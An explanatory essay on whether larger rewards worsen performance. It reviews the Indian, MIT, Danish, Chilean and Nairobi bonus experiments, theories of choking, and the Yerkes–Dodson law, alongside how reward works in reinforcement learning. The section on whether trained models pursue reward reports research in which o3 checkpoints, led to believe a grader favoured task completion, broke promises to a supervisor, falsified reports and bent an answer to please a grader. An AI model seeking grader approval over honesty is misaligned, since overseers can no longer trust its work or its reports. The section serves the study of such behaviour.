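# When larger rewards make performance worse, in people and in reinforcement learning

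## What reward size means for a worker and for a learning algorithm

Reward magnitude is the size of a reward, as distinct from the behaviour that earns it. Psychologists and economists have found cases where larger rewards seem to make people perform worse, although most people who set rewards assume that raising them improves results or at worst wastes money. A related question arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program towards whatever scored well. Engineers call this number a reward too. The shared term can lead people to apply lessons about pay to algorithms, but whether those lessons hold depends on what a reward does in each setting.

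*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people in a rural Indian town played games of memory, aim and dexterity for money. The best-paid players could earn 400 rupees a game, when average spending in rural India was 495 rupees a month. They reached the top standard in 6.3 percent of their games, compared with 25.6 percent for players who could earn 4 rupees a game.

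### Three routes to a worse result

Paying by results assumes that a larger payment raises effort and that more effort raises performance. Ariely and colleagues separate these two assumptions, and either can fail without the other. The first failed when students collecting donations door to door visited fewer houses for a small commission than for no pay, and when New York cab drivers went home early on days when their hourly earnings were high. When the second fails, people try at least as hard as before but perform worse. Psychologists use the term choking for performing below one's usual level because more depends on the result.

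This scheme leaves out a third failure, in which effort goes to the wrong thing, because it assumes that the score is what the payer wants. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls closed, they may work harder and close more calls, with no loss of skill, but solve fewer problems.

A poor final result does not reveal which of these happened. Several measurements taken together usually can:

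| Route | Time spent, visible effort | Output that counts for pay | Quality that does not count for pay | Share of the available money earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Falls | Falls | Usually falls | Falls |
| Less skill per unit of effort | Holds or rises | Falls | Usually falls | Falls |
| Effort on the wrong thing | Holds or rises | Rises | Falls | Rises |

The last column is easy to misread. When each success pays more, total earnings can rise even as play gets worse, so recording only total earnings can hide the decline. The Indian players offered the largest bonus took home far more rupees than those offered the smallest, but they earned 19.5 percent of the money available to them, compared with 35.4 percent for the smallest-bonus group.

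Effort is the hardest of these to observe when the work is mental. Ariely and colleagues addressed this by giving the same 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two four-minute tasks. One was alternating between two keys on a keyboard, which takes almost nothing except effort. The other was searching grids of numbers for the pair that adds to ten. A tenfold increase in pay improved performance at key-pressing but worsened it at adding. The money evidently made the students try harder at key-pressing, so it is unlikely to have made them try less hard at adding. The second route is therefore the natural explanation, though it remains an inference because nobody measured how hard they tried at adding.

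### Reinforcement learning in outline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state; in modern systems it is usually a neural network. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random and the temperature swings. Over many trials, the algorithm shifts the policy towards heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one.

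The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. The value function estimates the return from a given state. The advantage is how much better an action scored than expected. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 6 from a 65-degree room, the thermostat turns the heater on, and the actual return is 8. The estimated advantage is 2. If the value function had predicted 8, the estimated advantage would have been zero.

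The policy-gradient update, the rule behind a large family of algorithms, then changes the policy like this:

θ ← θ + α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The learning rate α is a small positive constant that sets the general pace of change. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action in that state. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ, so the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In practice the algorithm averages this update over many sampled actions.

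Reward enters the formula only through the advantage, so an action whose reward matched expectation changes nothing, however large the reward. In this plain version, multiplying all rewards by ten makes every step ten times as long, although many working algorithms rescale the numbers first.

For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and a single reward covers all of it. That reward may come from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers who train on human preferences generally add a KL penalty, which uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. A larger coefficient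 β gives the penalty more weight and keeps the model closer to its starting point. The effect of a reward's size therefore also depends on β. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason through problems now omit the penalty.

### Pay announced beforehand, scores applied afterwards

The Indian players knew before they threw the first ball how much a good game would earn them, and knowing this could excite, frighten or distract them while they played. This was an announced incentive, a reward made known before the task, which can change behaviour at once.

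Standard reinforcement learning runs in a different order. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes how the model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores them, and only then does the algorithm update the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely in the next batch. The model never receives the score as an input. The score is a training signal, which changes later behaviour by updating the parameters. On its first attempt at a new problem, a policy will therefore produce the same distribution of answers whether the designer has set the reward for success at 1 or at 1,000, and the larger reward can affect its answers only from the next update onwards.

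Ringer compares reinforcement learning to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds from those that do, rather than to the usual trainer who rewards a dog with biscuits. The analogy correctly places selection after the behavior, but it leaves out reward size. A dog either breeds or does not, whereas the policy-gradient update weights each action by the size of its advantage. Reward size therefore affects training through the updates, not through anticipation of the reward.

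People and machines can each receive both kinds of reward. A worker learns from an unexpected bonus after the work is done, much as an algorithm learns from a training signal. A commenter on Ringer's essay pointed out that a designer could feed the reward to the model as an input, though common methods don't. Anyone can also mention rewards in a language model's prompt.

### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

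Whether reward acts on a system only from outside depends on what training produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers had this wrong. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He thought many people expected capable trained systems to be reward optimizers more or less by definition.

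His argument starts from the update rule, under which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen its recognition of rubbish and the movements that pick it up. They strengthen computations about reward only if those were already running and helped to produce the action. If the robot later comes to understand the button accurately, it will recognise that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing. A robot trained to want tidy rooms has no evident motive to do that. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since becoming more inclined to press it would leave more rubbish on the floor.

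Turner disputed the inference that, because training selects for high reward, it should yield systems that want reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness, and it did not. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and, if the goal happens to be the only red object around, for reaching red things. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy, but they assume more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive, and Turner observed that a person's own learning does not force them to cross the world to try cocaine.

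Reward acts by changing parameters because that is how the algorithm works, but Turner's claim that training will rarely produce a system aimed mainly at reward is a forecast. He qualified it by saying that he expected capable agents to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as many people seem to. He later added that the essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment to plan with. He also said that he had not analysed what happens when training begins from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case.

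Critics have focused on both limits. A 2024 forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The second limit seems more serious. Turner's robot starts training with no knowledge of reward, but a language model has already absorbed a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders. From the first episode, it can already be computing what the grader will reward, and the updates can strengthen those computations. Training across many tasks might then favour them because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues, a pattern that applies everywhere is reinforced in more circumstances than one that applies only to sonnets or mazes. Turner had noticed this possibility himself, and replied that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

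Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models and found that their written reasoning mentioned how a task was being graded or overseen more often as reinforcement learning for capability went on. Such reasoning may not affect what a model does, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They took checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from an o3 run without safety training and fine-tuned two versions of each on thousands of invented articles and memos. In the documents for one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The documents for the other version swapped these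 preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise that as a test.

Each version then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, the version trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the version trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap also widened in a task about falsifying reports. It widened on average over 14 coding evaluations when the grader and its rivals disagreed only about style, such as single or double quotation marks, although the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main evaluations. When the documents described users and leadership as wanting different things and didn't mention the grader, the gap barely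 changed over training. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better.

This is a substantial reply to Turner, though it does not quite meet his definition. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the promise task, finishing the job also pleased the grader, so the model never had to choose reward over the task. A transcript in their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, comes closer to Turner's definition, though the researchers picked it by hand. Asked for a random odd number, a late checkpoint found stray text about a grader that favoured even numbers and returned 4.

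The experiments also did not compare rewards of different sizes; the documents changed which behaviour the grader favoured. If Turner is right about a given model, a larger reward only produces a larger update to its parameters. If the model has come to act on its beliefs about reward, believing that more is at stake might change its behaviour during the task, as the promise of 400 rupees apparently did for the players in India.

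## Very large bonuses and skilled tasks

The games in rural India were the first of three experiments by Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar. They remain the main evidence that a very large bonus can worsen performance. Ariely and colleagues circulated the results as a working paper in 2005 and published a version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009. Their summary became slightly firmer, from saying in 2005 that high rewards "can have detrimental effects on performance" to saying in 2009 that very high rewards "had a detrimental effect". In both versions they allowed for "some important exceptions", which are broad.

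### Six games and three sizes of prize

Research assistants from a college in Madurai ran the Indian experiment late in 2002 without knowing its hypothesis. They tested 87 residents of a rural town, one at a time. The residents had 5.6 years of schooling on average, about half owned a television, and none owned a car. Each person was randomly assigned a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees a game, and everyone played the same six games in random order. A "very good" score earned the full prize, a "good" score earned half, and anything lower earned nothing. A player in the 400-rupee group who scored "very good" in all six games would have earned 2,400 rupees, nearly five months of average rural spending.

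In Packing Quarters, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame that easily holds eight. They had one attempt and earned the full prize only if they finished within two minutes. Simon is an electronic toy that flashes a sequence of coloured lights for the player to repeat. In the recall game, the experimenter read out digits, stopped without warning and asked for the last three. The other games needed a steady hand. In Labyrinth, players tilted a board to steer a steel ball past holes; in Dart Ball, they threw tennis balls at a Velcro target; and in Roll-Up, they parted two rods to drop a ball into the farthest slot.

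The 2005 working paper gives results for each game:

| Game (unit of average score) | Very good, 4 rupees | Very good, 40 rupees | Very good, 400 rupees | Average score at 4, 40 and 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters (seconds taken; lower is better) | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 202, 186, 236 |
| Simon (lights repeated) | 32.1% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 6.5, 6.3, 5.2 |
| Recall (correct trials out of 14) | 42.9% | 36.7% | 20.7% | 4.9, 5.5, 4.6 |
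| Labyrinth (holes passed) | 21.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.9, 4.6, 4.1 |
| Dart Ball (hits out of 20) | 10.7% | 23.3% | 6.9% | 2.8, 3.6, 2.9 |
| Roll-Up (hits out of 20) | 21.4% | 20.0% | 3.5% | 1.8, 1.8, 1.2 |

These percentages imply groups of 28, 30 and 29 people. The 400-rupee group reached the very good standard 11 times in 174 games, and six of those 11 were in digit recall. The 4-rupee group reached it 43 times in 168 games (25.6 percent) and the 40-rupee group 40 times in 180 (22.2 percent). Overall, raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference, but raising it from 40 to 400 made a large one. In Labyrinth, however, most of the drop in performance had already appeared at 40 rupees.

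Ariely and colleagues expected large prizes to hurt creativity and motor skill but thought they might help with Simon and recall, which reward sustained concentration. The results for those two games followed the same pattern as the rest. One explanation the researchers offer is that the top prize was too large for all of the games, and that a prize between 40 and 400 rupees might have affected the games differently.

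Based on the share of available money each group won, the average player earned about 470 rupees in the top group and about 8.50 rupees in the bottom group. The top group therefore cost about 55 times as much per person and produced a quarter as many very good results.

### Small groups and sharp cut-offs

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The statistical test correctly treats each villager as one unit and gives a p-value below 0.001. If prize size made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

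The evidence for any single game is weaker. Ariely and colleagues compared the 400-rupee group with the other two groups combined. By share of available money, the 400-rupee group did significantly worse at Simon, Labyrinth and Packing Quarters. By the rate of very good scores, it did significantly worse at Simon, Roll-Up and Packing Quarters. Only Simon and Packing Quarters were significant on both measures, and they would remain so after a standard correction for testing six games. Dart Ball showed no significant effect on either measure, and the 400-rupee group won a larger share of the available money in that game than the 4-rupee group did, 22.4 percent against 17.9.

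With 30 people or fewer in a group, one more very good score raises a game's percentage by over three points. The pay thresholds can also make a small drop look large. In the recall game, the average fell only from 4.9 correct trials with the smallest prize to 4.6 with the largest, but the share of very good scores halved because a few more people fell short of the cut-off of six. In Packing Quarters, the fall is clear however it is measured. Only three of the 29 players with 400 rupees at stake solved the puzzle within four minutes, compared with eight of 28 and 13 of 30 in the other groups.

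The players were new to most of these games, played each one once, and stood to win sums far outside their experience. A sales manager who has received a large annual bonus for ten years is in a different position. Ariely and colleagues recognized some of these limits and designed their second experiment partly as a check, with familiar tasks, a practice round and students at a wealthy university.

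### Adding, key-pressing and an audience

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 24 students first did an adding task and a key-pressing task, unpaid, for four minutes each. They then did both tasks at one level of pay and both again at the other, with half the students starting at the high level. On the low scale, the adding task paid nothing for solving nine or fewer number grids, $15 for ten, and $1.50 for each further grid, up to a total of $30. Key-pressing paid $15 for 600 alternations between the two keys, rising to $30 at about 750. The high scale paid ten times as much, so a student could earn up to $300 for four minutes' work. The researchers chose to run the experiment at the end of the semester, when students tend to be short of money.

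Higher pay clearly raised key-pressing, with p-values below 0.001. The fall in adding was less clear, with a p-value of 0.014 when measured by share of the available money and 0.056, just outside the usual limit of 0.05, when measured by whether students reached the ten-grid threshold. The order of the pay levels made no detectable difference. Ariely and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were not simply reading a large prize as a warning that the task was hard.

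The tests have 91 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating random variation, which is too many for a study of 24 people. Each of the 24 students did two tasks at two levels of pay, giving 96 scores. A model with an overall average and terms for pay, task, their interaction and order estimates five parameters, which leaves exactly 91. The analysis therefore seems to have treated the 96 scores as if they came from 96 different people. The problem is clearest in the test for order, which compares two groups of 12 students and can have at most 22 error degrees of freedom.

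This did not necessarily exaggerate the effect of pay. A student who is quick at adding is probably quick at both levels of pay, so comparing each student's scores at the two levels would remove that source of noise and might give a stronger result. But if students differ a lot in how they react to money, 24 of them are much weaker evidence than 96 would be. The improvement in key-pressing is large enough that it would probably remain statistically significant in either case, but the decline in adding is close enough to the threshold that it might not.

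The third experiment, at the University of Chicago, varied whether people were watched while they worked. Thirty-nine students solved anagrams, three to a one-minute trial, sometimes privately and sometimes standing in front of the group. They earned 33 cents for each correct anagram in both settings. On average, they solved 1.16 per trial in private and 0.67 in public, with no difference between men and women. This is good evidence that being watched can hurt performance, which matters for theories of why skill fails under pressure, but the experiment didn't test whether larger payments have the same effect.

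Ariely and colleagues conclude that higher incentives worsened performance in eight of their nine tasks. These eight include the anagrams, where the incentive was an audience, and Dart Ball, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Performance fell with higher pay in seven tasks, and in two of them the drop was statistically significant on both of the paper's main measures. In the adding task, it was significant on one measure and narrowly missed significance on the other.

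### What happened when others gave people the adding task

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Indian experiment using the same games and a prize worth most of a month's spending. Other researchers have repeated the adding task, which is cheap and quick to run.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, paid 149 people at a Danish university lab either 2 or 10 kroner for each problem solved, with no threshold to reach. The participants spent ten minutes on the number grids and ten on anagrams. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, and added 68 of the participants during peer review to make the result more reliable. The better-paid group solved about two more problems than the other group, against an average of 22.5. This difference could well be chance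 (p = 0.12), but it was in the opposite direction from the one at MIT. The better-paid group did not report significantly more effort, less enjoyment or poorer focus.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz write that their sample could identify a correlation of 0.161 between pay and performance, but this overstates the study's sensitivity. That is the smallest observed correlation that would have been statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true effect that large about half the time. They also re-analysed the MIT adding data, which they obtained from Ariely and his co-authors, counting grids solved instead of money won, and found an effect of 0.351 in favour of low pay. Their own study of 149 people would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. However, the Danish stakes were modest. The best-paid participant earned 470 kroner, about 63 euros, for forty minutes.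 The experiment makes it unlikely that a fivefold increase in ordinary lab pay does much harm, but it doesn't show what would happen at $300.

Macera (2025) used stakes closer to the original in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives*. In this study, 293 students at three Chilean universities did the adding task. Low pay was about $13 for ten grids and $1.60 for each one after that, and high pay was ten times as much. A student who solved all 20 grids at the high rate would have earned nearly $300, about what a research assistant there makes in a month. Every student worked at both rates, in random order.

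Her baseline group consisted of 144 students who had answered a flyer that did not mention the task. They solved 6.18 grids on average at low pay and 0.36 fewer at high pay, a fall of 6 percent. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary by chance, was 0.27. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.88 grids (14 percent) to a gain of 0.16 (3 percent). Taken alone, this result is compatible with no effect and with a fall large enough to matter to an employer.

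Macera's interval does not seem compatible with a fall as large as the one at MIT. If the figure of 0.351 is a correlation, as the Danish comparison implies, then the MIT students' performance fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread between people. In the baseline group, that would be about two and a half grids, which is far outside the interval.

Few students in her experiment earned anything for solving grids, which weakens this conclusion. Only 16 percent of the baseline students reached the required ten grids at low pay, and 12.5 percent did at high pay. Many probably expected to fall short, because they had averaged about five grids in four minutes in the unpaid round. A prize of $133 puts little pressure on someone who does not expect to get near it, so the Chilean students may have stayed fairly steady partly because most of them had much less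 at stake than the pay scale suggests.

Macera emphasizes the differences between students more than the average. Half the baseline students did worse at high pay, by 2.9 grids on average, and 40 percent did better, by 2.7. She interprets this as two groups of people who respond to money in opposite ways. The split is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because anyone's score changes from one four-minute round to the next. Her standard error implies that the change from low pay to high pay had a standard deviation of about 3.2 grids across students. If the number of grids solved followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of six, the difference between two rounds would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 even if pay had no effect. High pay may well make some people perform worse and others better, but two rounds per person are not enough to identify them.

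Her comparisons between groups are more informative. The 84 students recruited with a second flyer, which read "Are you fast at adding up numbers?", improved by 12 percent at high pay, from 7.43 grids to 8.30. Another 65 students, recruited with the neutral flyer, could practise for up to 20 minutes before the paid rounds, and they improved by 9 percent, from 6.26 to 6.79. Both groups responded significantly better to high pay than the baseline group did, though the practice result was only just significant (p = 0.043). The students who answered the second flyer were self-selected and differed from the others in many ways. They were faster before any money was involved, and fewer of them were women. Self-selection is less of a problem for the practice result because Macera assigned practice at random within the later sessions, but that comparison also includes baseline students from 2015,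 when no one was offered practice.

This is the most useful finding in the group for employers, since they rarely offer a month's pay for a new hire's first morning of work without explaining the job. It is a little hard to reconcile with the MIT experiment. Those students also had a practice round, though it lasted only four minutes, and were presumably good with numbers, yet they apparently did worse when the pay went up.

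### A month's income for one right answer

The largest test of very high stakes took place in Nairobi, where Enke, Gneezy and colleagues recruited 1,236 university students for *Cognitive Biases* (2023). Uri Gneezy had also worked on the original Indian study. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two more on a different kind of problem. The computer picked one of the second two at random and paid a bonus if the answer was right. Depending on the session, the bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, which was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

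The questions came from research on common errors of reasoning. One was a local version of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another question, students had to give the probability that a woman has cancer after a positive mammogram, given how rare the disease is. In others, they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, or make an estimate just after seeing an irrelevant number.

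Students spent 39 percent longer on each question with the large bonus than with the small one. This is fairly direct evidence of extra effort, and the Indian study had no comparable evidence. Accuracy barely changed. The share of correct answers rose by about ten percentage points, from 38 percent, on bat-and-ball questions, and did not change significantly on any other kind of problem. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students had forecast that the larger bonus would produce an average improvement in performance of about 25 percent, which was much too optimistic.

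Enke and colleagues wanted to know whether large bonuses reduce errors, so they stress that their data allow only a small improvement. For the question of choking, it matters more how large a decline the data allow. Across all problems with a simple right or wrong answer, the large bonus raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. That is compatible with no change, but hardly with a fall of more than about a point. Performance on some problems had little room to fall, since students with the small bonus got only 11 percent of the abstractly worded probability questions right. But 59 percent solved the easier card problem with the small bonus, which left room for a large fall, and students did very slightly better on it with a month's income at stake.

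The students also reported about the same confidence in their answers at both levels of pay. This is further evidence against the idea that people take a huge prize as a sign that a task is too hard for them.

Bonuses of roughly the same size relative to income went with a collapse in performance in one experiment and little change in the other. The clearest difference between the experiments is how much time they allowed. The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes, more than any of them used, so they could respond to the money by thinking for longer. The villagers had a few minutes for the puzzle and a fixed number of tries at everything else, so extra effort had fewer ways to help them and a brief lapse hurt their results more. The groups also differed in schooling and familiarity with tests, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the importance of time remains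 a plausible guess.

Performance can also fall at higher pay when the sums are trivial. Pokorny (2008), in *Pay--but do not pay too much*, found that effort first rose and then fell as she strengthened the incentive. According to Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz, her German participants received a flat 5 euros and answered questions like those in an IQ test for a further 0, 1, 5 or 50 euro cents each. Those offered 1 cent did better than those offered nothing or 50 cents. Fifty cents seems too little to overwhelm anyone, and Pokorny explains the pattern through effort, using a model of workers who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Macera cites her result alongside the finding on large bonuses, but if Pokorny is right, people simply tried less, and the result is poor support for the claim that large bonuses disrupt skill. The pattern may also not be very stable, since an earlier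 experiment in Israel with the same questions found the best performance at the highest rates of pay.

### Whether to trust the original data

Nobody has repeated the Indian experiment, so confidence in its result depends more than usual on trust in the people who reported it. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper on honesty that Ariely had co-written, after a post on the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the paper's experiment on car-insurance customers. Ariely denied fabricating the data.

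That affair concerns a different experiment, with data from a different source. It is not evidence that anyone altered the scores from India, which local assistants collected face to face, or those from MIT, but it makes accepting a striking result on reputation alone less reasonable. Two checks give the data slight support. Ariely and his co-authors sent the MIT adding data to Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz as soon as they asked, and the two found the decline in it. The percentages for the Indian games also correspond to whole numbers of people in groups of 28, 30 and 29, apart from slips in the last decimal place. An invented data set could pass both checks, so neither can replace a new experiment by other people.

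Another of Ariely's well-known findings has since failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated a 2002 study in which Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else reduce procrastination. In the new data, changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. This counts against the finding but is not a sign of misconduct, because honest results often fail to replicate. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), puts the share of experiments that replicate at 61 percent in economics and 36 percent in psychology. The Indian study belongs to both fields, so on those figures alone one might give it about an even chance of replicating. That estimate does not account for its small groups or the mixed results with the adding task.

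Gneezy still holds that very large rewards can make people choke. His 2026 article uses this as part of an argument against the rule that economists should always pay the people in their experiments according to performance. He argues that small payments can reduce effort, larger ones restore it, and much larger ones can harm performance on tasks that need memory, creativity or dexterity. He adds that people in economics experiments may be at risk too, because they often work against the clock or solve mathematical problems. He cites the Indian study, a 2014 report by Aarts and colleagues that merely promising a bonus can impair cognitive control, and some later work that includes a study of professional golfers.

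Gneezy's discussion of choking leaves out the Danish and Chilean experiments, both of which used a task from his own study and found no significant fall in performance in their main comparisons. He does discuss the Nairobi experiment, but in a separate passage on whether money cures biases, where he presents it as disappointing for people who believe in incentives. The result also counts against the idea that a month's income makes people choke. Gneezy says only that very high incentives "may" lead to a decline, which is consistent with the evidence. All of these experiments fit the narrower claim that a prize worth weeks of income can hurt the performance of people who get only a few quick attempts at a task they have hardly practised. Most of the support for that claim comes from 87 people in one Indian town.

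## Why high stakes disrupt skill, and whose

The players offered 400 rupees presumably wanted the money more than those offered 4, so lack of interest does not explain their worse results. Psychologists have proposed three other explanations, which differ on what pressure does to a person and therefore on which tasks and people it should harm.

### Monitoring, distraction and over-arousal

Roy Baumeister, the psychologist whose 1984 work gave choking its usual definition, thought that pressure makes people focus on themselves. A practised golfer putts without thinking about her wrists. When a lot depends on the putt, she may start to monitor each part of the stroke, as she did while learning it, and disrupt a movement she performs better automatically. If this monitoring theory is right, experts should suffer most because they have the most automatic skill to disrupt. Beginners already have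 to watch what they are doing, and extra attention might even help them.

According to the distraction theory, worry about the result uses up some of a person's working memory, the limited capacity for holding a few items in mind while working on them. Pressure should therefore harm mental arithmetic and half-learned skills, but not automatic ones. Katsumata (2023), in *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, describes a test of this by Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr. Students judged statements such as 47 ≡ 19 (mod 4), which is true because 47 minus 19 divides evenly by 4. Without added pressure, students with a large working memory were more accurate than the others on hard problems. Pressure removed this advantage but made no difference to accuracy on easy problems. Beilock and Carr suggested that these students needed their extra capacity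 to solve the hard problems, and did not have enough left when they also had to cope with pressure.

Behavioural economists and some neuroscientists prefer a simpler explanation, over-arousal, in which wanting something too much itself disrupts performance. If this is right, the harm should depend mainly on the size of the stake, not on how the person learned the skill or how much they know about it, and bodily signs of excitement should accompany it.

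These theories can all be right about different situations. Marci DeCaro, Beilock and colleagues argued in 2011 that payment for results mostly distracts people, whereas an audience mostly makes them monitor themselves. Katsumata also describes a study of experienced field-hockey players that is consistent with this. The players got worse when their peers watched and a camera recorded them for their coaches, but improved when the researchers offered only money.

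### What Yerkes and Dodson's mice learned

Accounts of the over-arousal theory usually cite the Yerkes–Dodson law. As textbooks now state it, performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines, and the decline begins earlier on difficult tasks. The law is based on *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908), which studied how quickly 40 mice learned to avoid an electric shock but did not measure arousal.

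Each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one. If it started into the black box, the experimenter pressed a key that gave it a shock. It had ten trials every morning until it made no mistakes for three days running. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock, and they made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

| Difference in brightness | Mice | Shock strengths tried | Strength at which mice learned fastest |
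|---|---|---|---|
| Large (easy choice) | 20 | Five, from 135 to 420 units | 420, the strongest |
| Medium | 12 | Three, roughly 125, 300 and 500 units | 300 |
| Small (hard choice) | 8 | Four, from 135 to 420 units | 195 |

The best shock was weaker when the choice was harder. But the hard task had only two mice at each shock strength, so one slow learner could have changed which strength looked best. Yerkes and Dodson thought these results no less conclusive than the others, which seems overconfident. At medium difficulty, learning slowed at about 500 units. They used only weaker shocks on the easy task, so learning might have slowed at 500 units there too.

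Even if the pattern is real, the experiment was very different from offering bonuses. The experimenters punished mice for errors and measured how fast the mice learned, not how well they performed a task they already knew. The shock came after an error, so it resembles a training signal more than an incentive announced in advance, though a mouse shocked one day may well have been frightened the next.

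Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, traces how this experiment became a law of human behaviour in management textbooks and concludes that the law has no basis in fact. He is particularly worried that managers use it to justify keeping their staff under stress. Rivera, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *From mice to music*, reviewed how the law is used in research on anxious musicians. They found little empirical support for it and were unsure whether it is valid. People may still do best at a middle level of excitement, but the evidence for that has to come from other research.

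### Tests of the mechanism

One way to separate the theories is to teach people the same skill in different ways. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had 64 students learn three eight-key sequences, typing with their weaker hand. About half saw a coloured square before each trial that told them which sequence was coming. The others believed the keys came in random order, and they got faster without knowing much about why. After 320 practice trials, everyone did 162 more with $5, $10 or $20 at stake on each. The researchers then picked one trial at random for each student and paid out if it had gone well.

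Only the students who had learned with the colour cues got worse at $20, although both groups should have if over-arousal causes choking. Judging from the reported statistics, the cue group's accuracy rose by between five and six percentage points from $5 to $10, then fell by about four at $20 (p = 0.046). The other group's accuracy barely changed, and the two groups' responses to the stakes differed fairly clearly (p = 0.013). In a second experiment, students who had learned without the cues received them just before the paid trials, and the size of the stake still had no significant effect on them. The cues alone therefore do not seem to have caused the decline.

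The Santa Barbara researchers favoured distraction over monitoring because performance fell no more on a sequence that students had practised 192 times than on one they had practised 32 times. On the monitoring theory, it should have fallen more on the more automatic sequence. This was a fairly weak test, since all the practice took less than an hour and nobody became an expert. The effect was also modest, as the affected students were still about as accurate at $20 as they had been at $5. But the researchers excluded five volunteers who had deliberately looked away from the amounts for fear that knowing them would hurt their performance, and who may have been the people most likely to choke.

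Brain scans have given more support to over-arousal. In 2009 Dean Mobbs and colleagues had people chase rewards through a computerised maze, and they caught the more valuable ones less often. Failures were associated with greater activity in the ventral midbrain, a region involved in motivation. Vikram Chib and colleagues reported in 2012 that performance on a movement task improved as the payment increased, then fell at the highest amounts. When people first saw the amount, activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, increased with its size. Once they began to move, activity was lower for larger amounts. People whose choices in a separate test showed a stronger dislike of losses had larger drops in both this activity and performance. Chib's group inferred that people first see a prize as something to gain and then, while acting, as something they might lose.

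In *Reappraisal of Incentives Ameliorates Choking Under Pressure* (2018), people choked significantly less when asked to think of a prize for success as a loss they would suffer if they failed. Their ventral striatum also responded less strongly to the size of the prize. This is surprising if fear of loss causes choking. Perhaps the cause is switching between seeing the prize as a gain and seeing it as a loss halfway through, and people who think of a loss from the start avoid the switch, but the result does not establish this.

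The same researchers measured skin conductance, which increases with sweating. It varied with the size of the prize and was exaggerated on high-stakes attempts that failed. When people thought of the prize as a loss, the exaggeration disappeared. The researchers presented this as the first experimental link between bodily arousal and choking. However, people may sweat more because they can tell they are failing, so the link does not show that arousal came first.

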